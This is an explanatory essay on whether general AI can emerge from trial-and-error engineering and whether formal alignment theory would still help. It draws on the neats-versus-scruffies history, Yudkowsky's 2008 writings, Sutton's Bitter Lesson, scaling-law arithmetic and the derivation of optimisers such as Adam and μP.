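# Can general AI be built by trial and error, and would formal safety theory still be useful?

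## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (general AI, or AGI) means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, though definitions differ on how many tasks count and how well the system must do them. Researchers have disagreed about how to build one since the early decades of the field. Some expected to develop a mathematical account of intelligence first and build the machine from it, while others expected to succeed by trying things, measuring the results and keeping whatever worked. Since at least 2008 the disagreement has also been about safety. One group of researchers proposed using definitions and proofs to work out in advance how an advanced AI system ought to reason, so that its builders could make it pursue what they intend, a problem known as alignment. Their critics replied that trial and error would produce general AI,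 and that proofs about ideal reasoners would not apply to it.

The question therefore has two parts, whether general AI could come from trial and error and, if so, whether proofs about ideal reasoners would help make it safe. An ideal reasoner is a mathematical model, for instance an agent that assigns a probability to every way the world might be, revises all of those probabilities correctly after each observation, and then picks the action with the best expected result, no matter how much computation this takes. No physical machine can do that. A "yes" to the first part doesn't settle the second, because a theory that isn't needed to build general AI could still help make it safe.

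### Three meanings of "non-mathematical"

People on both sides describe trial-and-error AI as "hacky", "heuristic" or "non-mathematical", and they do not always mean the same thing.

Sometimes they mean that **the design isn't based on a theory of intelligence**. A bridge engineer can use mechanics to explain before construction why the bridge should stand, but an AI builder without such a theory can only report afterwards that the system is capable.

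Sometimes people use "trial and error" to mean that programmers **make choices by experiment**, whereas in a more mature field they would derive them from theory. For example, a programmer might try six settings and keep the one with the best score.

And sometimes they mean that **nobody can state how the finished system works inside**, even with every number in it open to inspection.

In practice, a program can be mathematical in some of these ways and not others. A programmer writing a classic chess program has an exact theory of what the program is searching for, but may decide how many points a bishop is worth by letting the program play thousands of games. A hand-written program full of special cases has no theory behind it and involves a lot of trial and error, but a patient reader can follow every line. Today's large neural networks are non-mathematical in all three ways. They also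 consist entirely of exact arithmetic, which is why two people can argue for a long time over whether modern AI "is mathematical" without disagreeing about any fact.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers called weights. A procedure called gradient descent finds the weights, so nobody sets them by hand. The procedure can be explained using a single weight.

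Suppose the whole network is "multiply the input by the weight". The training data hold one example: for the input 2, the right output is 10. The weight happens to start at 3, so the network outputs 6, which is 4 too low. Squaring the miss gives an error of 16. The next thing to know is how the error changes as the weight changes, that is, the slope of the error at the current weight. The error is (2 × weight − 10)², and by ordinary calculus its slope is 4 × (2 × weight − 10), which at a weight of 3 comes to −16. The minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the error. The update rule is:

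new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 3 − 0.1 × (−16) = 4.6. The network now outputs 9.2, and the error has dropped from 16 to 0.64. A second round gives a weight of 4.92 and an output of 9.84. The weight is approaching the correct value, 5, even though the procedure was never given that value.

Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson for beginners, describes the same loop for a model with a weight and a bias (a number the model adds at the end). The loop starts with random values near zero, calculates the error, finds the direction that reduces it, moves the values a small amount that way, and repeats until the error stops falling. A large network runs this loop on billions of weights at once. In a language model, the error measures how little probability the network gave to the word that actually came next in a text.

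All three meanings of "non-mathematical" show up in this small example, or in what happens to it at scale. Nothing in the update rule concerns intelligence, language or reasoning, and the same rule could fit a curve to rainfall figures. Someone also has to choose the step size. At 0.3 instead of 0.1, the first update overshoots to a weight of 7.8, the output goes from 4 too low to 5.6 too high, and every further step increases the error. For a single weight, algebra shows that any step size below 0.25 is safe here. For a large network, engineers usually have no such formula, so they try several values. Even a University of Milan lesson, also titled *Linear regression*, sets the step size to 0.01 "arbitrarily". Finally, a weight of 5 in the toy network has an obvious reading, "multiply by five". In a network with billions of weights, each multiplication feeds into thousands of others, and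 no single weight can be read that way.

According to Google's lesson, the error of a linear model is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so gradient descent is guaranteed to reach its lowest point. The error of a deep network has no such simple shape, so this guarantee doesn't hold, but engineers use gradient descent anyway because it works.

### Neats and scruffies

AI researchers have had names for the two temperaments since at least 1981. In *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science*, an address to the Cognitive Science Society, Abelson (1981) described "neats", who want things orderly and predictable, and "scruffies", who take life's disorder as it comes. He credited the distinction to a colleague he did not name, Roger Schank, with whom he worked at Yale on programs that understood stories. Historians have kept the labels. According to *Pluralizing Logics*, neats modelled knowledge in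 formal logic and wanted their systems to be sound and complete, while scruffies wanted systems that worked, even if they were messy.

Abelson called the Yale programs "quintessentially scruffy" and acknowledged a drawback. They relied on scripts, stereotyped sequences of events such as a visit to a restaurant. A prankster could have given one of them a script in which the customer eats the bill and hands the food to the cashier, and the program would have accepted it. The programmers knew what makes a restaurant visit sensible but had not put those rules in the code. Abelson still thought it was better to start scruffy and tidy up later than to start neat and loosen up, because a researcher who cares most about formal tractability will only study what the formalism can handle. His example was rational decision theory, which predicts people's choices from probabilities and utilities, but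 which human subjects "overwhelmingly" disobeyed. Critics of safety theory later made much the same complaint about using ideal reasoners to model machines.

The split was also geographical. In *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?*, Engelson, Hirst and colleagues (1996) compared recollections on an internet newsgroup. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman remembered Stanford in the 1970s as the home of logic, theorem provers and general-purpose methods. At MIT, under Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, people held that clean general methods could not work and that a program needed a lot of knowledge specific to its subject. There were exceptions in both places (Schank himself had come from Stanford). Sloman also noticed that neural networks, on their return in the 1980s, did not fit the classification. Their designers used a good deal of neat mathematics, but the networks behaved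 in ways that were scruffy and hard to understand, as is still largely the case.

Sloman wanted neat systems but thought he had a neat theory of why working ones would always be scruffy. A mind with many beliefs doesn't have time to check them all for contradictions. It will make mistakes because it sees only part of a changing world. To act in time, it must also save the results of earlier reasoning, so one early mistake leaves many wrong conclusions that the system can only find and fix piecemeal. If this is right, better engineering cannot make a general AI an ideal reasoner, but we can't infer from this how large or how dangerous its departures from the ideal will be.

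Minsky (1990), *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, made the fullest case for scruffiness. It argued that AI researchers had been copying physics, with its few deep laws, when they should "take our cue from biology". On Minsky's account, a brain is made of thousands of specialised subsystems that evolution accumulated over hundreds of millions of years, and a small set of axioms will not describe it. He blamed the rigidity of logic-based programs on too much concern with consistency and provability. He thought that concern would be appropriate later, but was premature in such an immature field. He also thought that neural networks had too little structure to parse a sentence or reason towards a goal, and wanted systems that combined many methods. He underestimated what networks could do. His claim that capable systems might come without a unified theory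 has held up much better, although the method that produced them was much more uniform than he expected.

Many people declined to pick a side. Poirier (2025), in *Neat Versus Scruffy*, treats "neat" and "scruffy" as categories that researchers of the 1970s and 1980s applied to one another. Some of those researchers published attempts to combine the two approaches. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, his 2009 history of the field, Nils Nilsson, a central figure on the logic side, concluded that a subject as young as AI needs both. In his view, scruffies are better at exploring beyond established theory, and neats then put the new knowledge into a form that people can teach, write down and remember.

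Nilsson divides the work into exploration first and theory afterwards. That order is acceptable when a failed program wastes only a few hours of work. The safety debate is about whether it is still acceptable when the program is more capable than its makers.

### MIRI and the case for theory in advance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was for many years the main advocate of developing safety theory before building general AI. According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute changed direction. It took its present name in 2013. Around then it concentrated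 on agent foundations, the study of idealised models of reasoning and decision-making, to clear up confusion about what advanced AI would be. It has since shifted to public warnings and policy. MIRI now expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment, and it calls for a halt to AI development until alignment is solved.

The clearest plan for developing theory in advance is MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing plus a gut feeling is not enough for a system whose mistakes could be catastrophic, and that its designers need to know precisely what problem the system is solving and why this particular system should solve it. Explaining why a particular system works has to wait until the system exists, but the problem can be stated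 beforehand, and this was the foundational research they wanted done early. They used chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position in the way that each step of a sum follows from the last. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which is to list every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, then work backwards from the final positions to find the best move now. No computer can build this whole tree of moves, but it defines what a practical chess program is approximating, and they thought that without it a programmer could hardly justify confidence in any shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence, including an account of how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. They chose problems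 that few others were working on, and left out program verification, which they considered vital, because it already had an active research community.

### The argument as a chain

The case against this programme has a simple structure, although few of the people who make it lay it out in full:

1. Heuristic methods suffice to build general AI.
2. The systems that come out of them do not fit the theory of ideal reasoners.
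3. The theory comes too late: builders will have general AI before theorists have finished.
4. So the theory is of little use for safety.

MIRI's 2014 agenda accepts that the first claim may be true. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that systems built from "poorly understood heuristics" might create or attain superintelligence for reasons nobody quite understands, and that people would then be unlikely to align them. Both sides can therefore start from the premise that trial and error could succeed. The critic concludes that theory would then be irrelevant, while the agenda concludes that theory is urgent because capable systems can arrive without it.

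The second and third claims are the ones on which evidence can change people's minds. How well trained networks match ideal reasoners can partly be measured. The timing depends on how fast each kind of work progresses, which people were already debating in 2013.

But even if the first three claims are all true, the fourth does not follow. In the second and third claims, "theory" means a blueprint, a description of the right way to reason which engineers would then implement. A theory that does not match the machine and arrives after it has failed as a blueprint. But the fourth claim is about every kind of usefulness, and a theory can be useful without anyone building from it.

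Steam power is a case where the first three claims held and the fourth was false. Tinkerers had engines pumping water out of mines more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. His theory described an ideal engine that nobody could build, without the leaks and friction of real ones. Yet he showed that the temperatures between which any engine works limit its efficiency, whatever its design, and engineers could use this to see where improvement was possible. The example refutes the inference, but it gives no reason to think that the existing theorems about ideal agents are as good as Carnot's. The owners of early steam engines could also survive a century of burst boilers before the theory arrived, and MIRI worries that the makers of a superintelligent system would not survive comparable failures.

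Mathematics can help in several ways with a machine that was not designed mathematically. Soares and Fallenstein claimed that a theory too idealised to run could still supply the concepts for designing and judging heuristic systems, as the game tree does for chess programs. Other theorists study the trained network instead of an ideal reasoner, asking what gradient descent tends to produce and why. A guarantee can also apply to a system from the outside, as a fuse limits the current to an appliance without anyone needing to know what the appliance does. The timing in the third claim assumes that theorists work at human speed, which would change if heuristically built AI systems became good enough at mathematics to do much of the work and people had some way to check the results.

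## How training and search produce abilities nobody designed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, spent much of 2008 criticising people who hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence, but his writings from that time show that he did not think they would fail. This matters for the first claim in the chain, that heuristic methods suffice to build general AI.

In the essay *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (December 2008), Yudkowsky listed five ways to make yourself believe that you can build AI without knowing how intelligence works: run the best available neural network on a supercomputer that performs as many operations per second as a brain, wait for the internet to become complex enough to be intelligent, type in an enormous number of common-sense facts, copy a human brain part by part, or simulate evolution. He added that the belief "is not necessarily false". Copying the brain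 and simulating evolution would "eventually work", he wrote, although simulating evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. He objected that people who built an AI this way would have no grounds for predicting that it would do anything good.

He had already made the same argument in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) likened early hopes for neural networks to alchemy, but he also described AI arriving through an "accretion of working algorithms" whose makers had no deep understanding of the combined system. He warned that this could lead to catastrophe, because makers who had succeeded without understanding might also believe, without understanding, that their AI was friendly. He argued later in the chapter that better hardware reduces the understanding a builder needs, but he saw no obvious reason why it would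 also make the AI friendlier.

So Yudkowsky held that building AI without understanding was possible and dangerous, but he misjudged which route would work. Of his five plans, the neural network on a supercomputer is the closest to what AI companies later did, though they also gave the network a vast amount of text to learn from. It was not one of the two plans he expected to succeed. He has since admitted that he was wrong to be so sceptical of neural networks.

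A commenter on *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a 2012 repost of Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong, objected to the claim that progress requires truly understanding what you are making: "No you don't. You can build things you don't understand." Yudkowsky had conceded nearly as much in the essay, though his tone made the concession easy to miss.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a harder objection in the original comments. (He and Yudkowsky were debating the future of AI at the time, and MIRI reprinted the exchange as a book in 2013.) Hanson wrote that some systems are just a mass of details, and you master them by mastering the details. He said anyone waiting for a powerful insight into intelligence should ask how often such insights come and how many would be needed. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anybody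 will find them in reasonable time. That is correct, but if the answer to either question is no, trial and error would be the only practical route.

### The argument from evolution

Genes vary at random, and natural selection favors the variants that leave more descendants. Over enough generations, this process produced human minds, which proves that general intelligence can arise without anyone understanding how intelligence works.

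The example of evolution is much weaker as a forecast. Evolution took billions of years to produce intelligence, with organisms across the whole planet evolving in parallel. We also could only have found ourselves on a planet where it succeeded, however rare such planets are. If intelligence is a rare outcome, a simulation of one Earth would probably not produce it, which is why Yudkowsky allowed for having to simulate "a quintillion planets".

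Evolution's record may make blind search look slower than it has to be. In a comment on the 2008 essay, someone named Jeff argued that Yudkowsky was underrating it. Jeff wrote that sexual reproduction combines two tested genomes in each child, which speeds up the search in proportion to the square root of the genome's length. For a genome with a million positions, the search would be a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky replied that he had based his estimate on how long evolution took on Earth, not on a calculation. But Earth's history is a single case of one search method, and engineers can use others.

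In a network with a billion weights, a search by mutation would change some weights and run the network, which would show only whether the score went up or down. Measuring how the error depends on every weight by nudging them one at a time would take about a billion runs for a single update. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, gets all billion slopes from one backward pass through the calculation, which takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Like natural selection, it works without any understanding of intelligence, but it uses far more information about which way to move.

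The weakness of neural network training is that it needs an error to reduce. Evolving organisms had to cope with whatever happened to them, while a network in training only has to do well on whatever its builders score. If some part of general intelligence never affects the score, a faster search won't necessarily find it. Builders have partly made up for this by training on human writing, which lets the network learn from the results of human thought, a source evolution didn't have.

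### Why more computation can replace insight

The best-known argument that computation beats insight comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward). In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claimed that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had won "by a large margin". His reason was that the price of computation falls exponentially, so far more of it is available soon after a project ends. A researcher planning a project treats the available computing power as fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to put in what people know about the subject, but this hand-written knowledge doesn't improve when computers do.

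Search and learning can both turn more computation into better performance. A chess program that searches deeper plays better without containing any more knowledge of chess. A typical position has around thirty legal moves, so looking one move further ahead for one side multiplies the work by about thirty, though good programs skip many of the branches. The work soon becomes too much for a fixed computer, but deeper searches become feasible as computers improve. A learning program can use the extra computation to play more games against itself or train on more examples.

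Sutton gave four cases. In 1997, a computer using deep search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had been encoding human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded at Go twenty years later, with a program that learned to judge positions by playing itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

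Sutton also concluded that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", so builders should put in only the methods for finding and capturing that complexity. Minsky had a similar view of minds but wanted builders to assemble many specialised methods themselves. Builders who follow Sutton's advice leave that assembly to the search, so they won't have designed what it finds and may not understand it.

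Sutton's evidence consists of historical cases that he chose. In each, success was easy to measure, by who won the game or whether the program had the right word. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the pattern but asks which problems are enough like search and learning for computation to solve them, and what researchers should do about the rest. In his computer vision example, Sutton says that modern networks use "only" convolution and certain invariances, but convolution, which applies the same small detector everywhere in an image, was itself a human idea about images that people built in. The lesson therefore supports the claim that a little built-in structure with a lot of computation works better than a lot of structure with little computation, but it doesn't show that human insight is unnecessary.

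### What a scaling law predicts

For language models, researchers can put numbers on what additional computation buys. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The A and B terms are the extra error from having a finite model and finite data, respectively.

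Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the original data points off a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters (N) trained on 20 billion tokens (D), the size penalty is 482.01/1,350, or 0.357, and the data penalty is 2085.43/5,863, or 0.356, so the loss is 2.530. Multiplying N by ten divides the size penalty by 10^0.3478, or 2.23, and multiplying D by ten divides the data penalty by 2.32. The table shows the results of making both changes twice. Its last column converts the loss into the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token.

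| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | 8.0% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 | 11.9% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 | 14.2% |

Each row needs about a hundred times the computation of the row above, because a model ten times as large processes ten times as much text. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the next by only 0.18. Improvement keeps coming, but at a rapidly rising price, and the probability can't exceed 16.2% however much anyone spends. (The last row also goes beyond the data, since the largest models in the original experiment had about 16 billion parameters.)

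People chose the formula's shape because it fitted, not because they had derived it from a theory of language or intelligence. The first fit was wrong because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors where they should have summed them, which made their software stop before it had found the best constants. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give about 20, which agrees with two other methods in Hoffmann's paper and with the model DeepMind built.

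Such a mistake can be hard to see within the tested range. For the smallest model in the table, the original constants (before rounding) give a loss of 2.531 and the corrected ones give 2.530. After the tenfold increase, the losses are 2.106 and 2.131 respectively. The original estimate of the irreducible error is 1.69, and the corrected one is 1.82. The corrected constants are also uncertain; for example, the standard error on B is 1,293, more than half of its value. The standard fitting routine starts from 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best result, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the choice of starting grid as "entirely heuristic". Still, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its guidance on how to divide computation between model size and data.

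Nobody can work out from the formula which abilities a model will have. Training on text can produce abilities because many of them help with prediction. Written text contains far too many sums to memorise, so weights that carry out addition reduce the error on sums the network has never encountered, and the network can learn addition without a programmer specifying it. But the loss is an average over all text. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The overall loss then falls by about 0.0005, one-sixtieth of the standard error on E, so the loss curve looks the same even though the model has gained an ability.

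Smooth progress can also produce a seemingly sudden ability when a task has many steps. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, will finish a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time. Someone who measured only completed tasks would see the ability appear from almost nothing.

After training a model to predict text, companies now also have it attempt problems many times, score the attempts, and adjust the weights to make the successful ones more likely. This combines Sutton's two methods, search and learning, and the 2022 formula doesn't cover it. People have to test the resulting systems to find out what they can do.

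### What the systems could do by autumn 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a closely watched test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. It consists of small interactive environments, like video games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

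*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 3 September 2026) reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the model was run with two different harnesses, the software that passes it observations and carries out its actions. The lower score comes from a Standard harness that works the same way for every company's models. The higher one comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information from earlier in the task that the model can still see. Managing context can matter a lot in a long game, because a player who loses track of a rule has to discover it again.

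The foundation rightly uses 62.7% to compare models. The 99.9% also matters to whether trial and error can build general AI, because people would use the whole system, and better bookkeeping around a network is as much a product of engineering as the network is. How much the 99.9% matters depends on whether the same features help on tasks that OpenAI didn't have in mind.

Other researchers measure the length of the tasks that AI can finish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but warned that its tasks cannot reliably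 measure anything longer. A correction in March had lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, far too little to explain the growth. But success half the time is a low standard for work that someone has to rely on, and tasks with a clear score suit AI better than much of the work people do.

Open-ended research is harder to score, and independent evidence suggests that agents do less well at it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a rate, and newer models have come out since. Still, they suggest that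 a system can write and run experiments long before it can produce a finding that experts accept.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. By the company's own measurements, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's claim is compatible with the independent result, because an intern can be very useful without being able to decide what is worth researching.

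### Is this general AI?

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. This is sensible. A system that couldn't learn an unfamiliar game would clearly lack something people have, but learning one doesn't guarantee that it could run a laboratory or manage a building site.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, also disputed in September 2026 that Astra is AGI. He has argued for many years that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, goes further in his criticism of language models. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) reports his view that they are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text captures little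 of the world, and that a system needs to learn how the physical world behaves in order to plan in it.

Critics have a reasonable case that no system is yet a general AI by the usual definition, which is one that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. The rejected research results and the amount of human intervention that OpenAI reports both support their case.

The reply is that the missing abilities are following the same trend as those that systems already have. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months with no new theory of intelligence. METR found that the time horizon behind the 16-hour figure has doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Another year of growth would bring it to about 58 hours at the slower rate, or about 275 hours, nearly seven working weeks, at the faster one. These projections differ by a factor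 of almost five, so neither is a reliable basis for planning. But if even the slower rate continued for several years, systems would be doing projects that take people months.

LeCun's view would look less likely if a system built mainly around a language model could do months of unsupervised work in many occupations, including ones that depend on predicting physical events. Marcus's view would look less likely if networks without added symbolic machinery became reliable on problems unlike anything in their training. The quick rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is already some evidence against the stronger versions of both views, but it is weaker evidence because companies could have trained for that kind of puzzle once the test was public. Those who expect the gaps to close should lose confidence if the length of tasks that models can complete levels off while spending on computation keeps growing,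 or if successive generations of models improve on every task that can be scored automatically while experts keep rejecting their research.

Even if LeCun is right, that would lend little support to the view that general AI has to wait for a theory of intelligence. The systems he wants to build in place of language models are also neural networks, whose abilities would come from training. Marcus's proposal would require more design, since someone has to choose the symbolic parts and how they connect to the learned ones, but engineers can make those choices by experiment too. Denying that heuristic methods suffice requires a stronger claim than either critic's, namely that search can't find some necessary part of intelligence with the resources engineers could obtain. Evolution shows that search can find all the parts given enough resources, and no evidence so far identifies a part that would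 require more than engineers could obtain.

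## How much mathematics went into today's models

A large language model combines parts that different people contributed over several decades, including a layout for the network, a rule for updating the weights and a way of choosing their starting values. People derived some of these parts from mathematical theory and found others by trial and error.

### Parts found by trying them

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the original design, a feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, replaces every negative number in the result with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix.

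In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried a more elaborate layer. He multiplied the input by two matrices, passed one result through a curved function, and multiplied the two results together number by number, so that one scaled the numbers in the other. He trained eight versions of the layer with equal numbers of weights and equal computation. The original finished with a loss of 1.677, and SwiGLU, which uses a curve called Swish, got 1.636. Swish without the extra matrix did slightly worse than the original, at 1.683, so someone testing the changes separately would have rejected it. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the results to "divine benevolence".

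SwiGLU became the most widely used GLU variant in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). Six years after Shazeer's tests, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the theoretical reasons for its success "poorly understood". It proposes an explanation based on conditioning, which is roughly how unevenly the error slopes in different directions. When the slopes are more even, it is easier to find a step size that suits all of them.

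Batch normalisation came with an explanation, but it was probably wrong. The technique rescales the numbers passing through a network so that they keep a fixed average and spread across each batch of training examples. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015 and argued that it reduces "internal covariate shift", in which the inputs to the later layers keep changing as the early layers learn, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, found no link between this shift and the gain in performance, and in one sense batch normalisation might not reduce the shift at all. They proposed instead that it makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) adds that nobody had defined the shift precisely, which makes the original explanation hard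 to refute. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook-style survey, includes a theorem about smoothing, but it guarantees a large effect only under certain conditions.

### An optimiser with a faulty proof

Adam, the most popular rule for updating weights, was published with an incorrect proof. Ordinary gradient descent uses the same step size for every weight. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent slopes and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight whose slopes are usually small therefore gets bigger steps than it would otherwise. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who introduced Adam, claimed to prove that on a simple class of problems its average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice.

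Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) found the mistake in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*. The proof assumed that Adam's effective step size never grows, but it can, because old slopes gradually lose weight in Adam's average. Their counterexample has a single weight that must stay between −1 and 1, and slopes that repeat in a cycle of three, for example 3, −1, −1. These add up to +1, so the best value is −1, and ordinary gradient descent goes there. Suppose Adam keeps only a tenth of the old average at each step. After the division, the steep slope counts for about 1.05 and the two shallow ones for 0.76 and 0.97. The shallow slopes together outweigh the steep one by 0.68 per cycle, so Adam goes to +1, the worst value in the range.

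Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which keeps the largest past average so that the step size can't grow. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) then identified a mistake in the proof for AMSGrad and gave a new proof. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) extended the failure result to all settings of Adam's two memory parameters. It also notes that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees, and that GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained with settings at which, by Reddi's theorem, Adam can fail.

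The engineers had a good excuse for this, reckless as it sounds. With GPT-3's settings, Heilman and Mohanty's formulas show that the three-step cycle sends Adam the wrong way only if the steep slope is between 2 and about 2.003. In that range the two ends are almost equally good, and the wrong one is worse by less than 0.002 per step on average. Longer cycles with rarer, steeper slopes can do more damage. But an engineer needs Adam to work only on the problem at hand, and can check that it does by watching the error fall. This excuse is much weaker for safety, where the worrying cases are often ones that nobody has tried.

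### Parts that people derived

The backward pass that calculates the slopes, called backpropagation, is the chain rule from ordinary calculus. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v. With an input of 2, u = 1 and v = 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 10, the squared error is 16, and its slope with respect to the output is 2 × (6 − 10) = −8. The slope for v is −8 times the number that v multiplies, which is 2, giving −16. The slope for u is −8 × 3 × 2 = −48. The −8 appears in both, so the computer calculates it once and passes it backwards. Because of this sharing, a single backward pass is enough, however deep the network is. The chain rule gives exact results for any network whose steps have slopes, so nobody had to discover by experiment that backpropagation calculates them correctly.

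Policy gradients, which companies use to train models by reward, also follow from a short derivation. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward. A program can't list all the answers, so it can't calculate the slope of this sum directly. But the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. Making that substitution turns the slope of the whole sum into an average over the model's own answers:

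slope of expected reward = average of (reward × slope of log probability)

The program can estimate this average from a sample of scored answers, which is a mathematical reason to expect the update to point in the right direction on average. The derivation doesn't determine how many samples to take or how large to make the update, and people have mostly settled those questions by experiment.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

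Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is a more recent case of theory replacing guesswork. Engineers have to choose both the step size, also called the learning rate, and the typical size of the random starting weights. Trying many values on a model that costs millions of dollars to train is too expensive, and values that suit a small model often fail on a large one. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten as the network's width, the number of values each layer passes on, grew from 256 to 8,192.

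This happens because the size of a sum depends on whether its terms cancel. If you add n random numbers, some positive and some negative, most of them cancel and the total is typically around √n. If they all have the same sign, the total grows like n. A network's starting weights are random, so the standard setup scales them on the assumption that their contributions will cancel. But even one update moves the weights in a direction that depends on the data, and their contributions start to have the same sign.

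Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, n hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight U, then by a weight V, and the output is the sum over all the units. In the standard setup the U weights are typically around 1 and the V weights around 1/√n. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to each V, where θ is a number that depends on the error. The new output therefore contains θ times the sum of all the U². These squares average 1, so their sum is about n. The first update changes the output by about 256θ in a network with 256 hidden units, and by about 8,192θ in one with 8,192.

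Dividing every learning rate by the width would stop the explosion, but in a transformer the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) would then learn almost nothing. μP instead gives each layer its own rule. In the small example, the V weights start at around 1/n, their learning rate is 1/n, and the learning rate for U is n. The troublesome term becomes θ × (1/n) × n = θ, whatever the width. Updating U adds another term, θ × n × (the sum of all the V²), which also comes to about θ because each V² is about 1/n².

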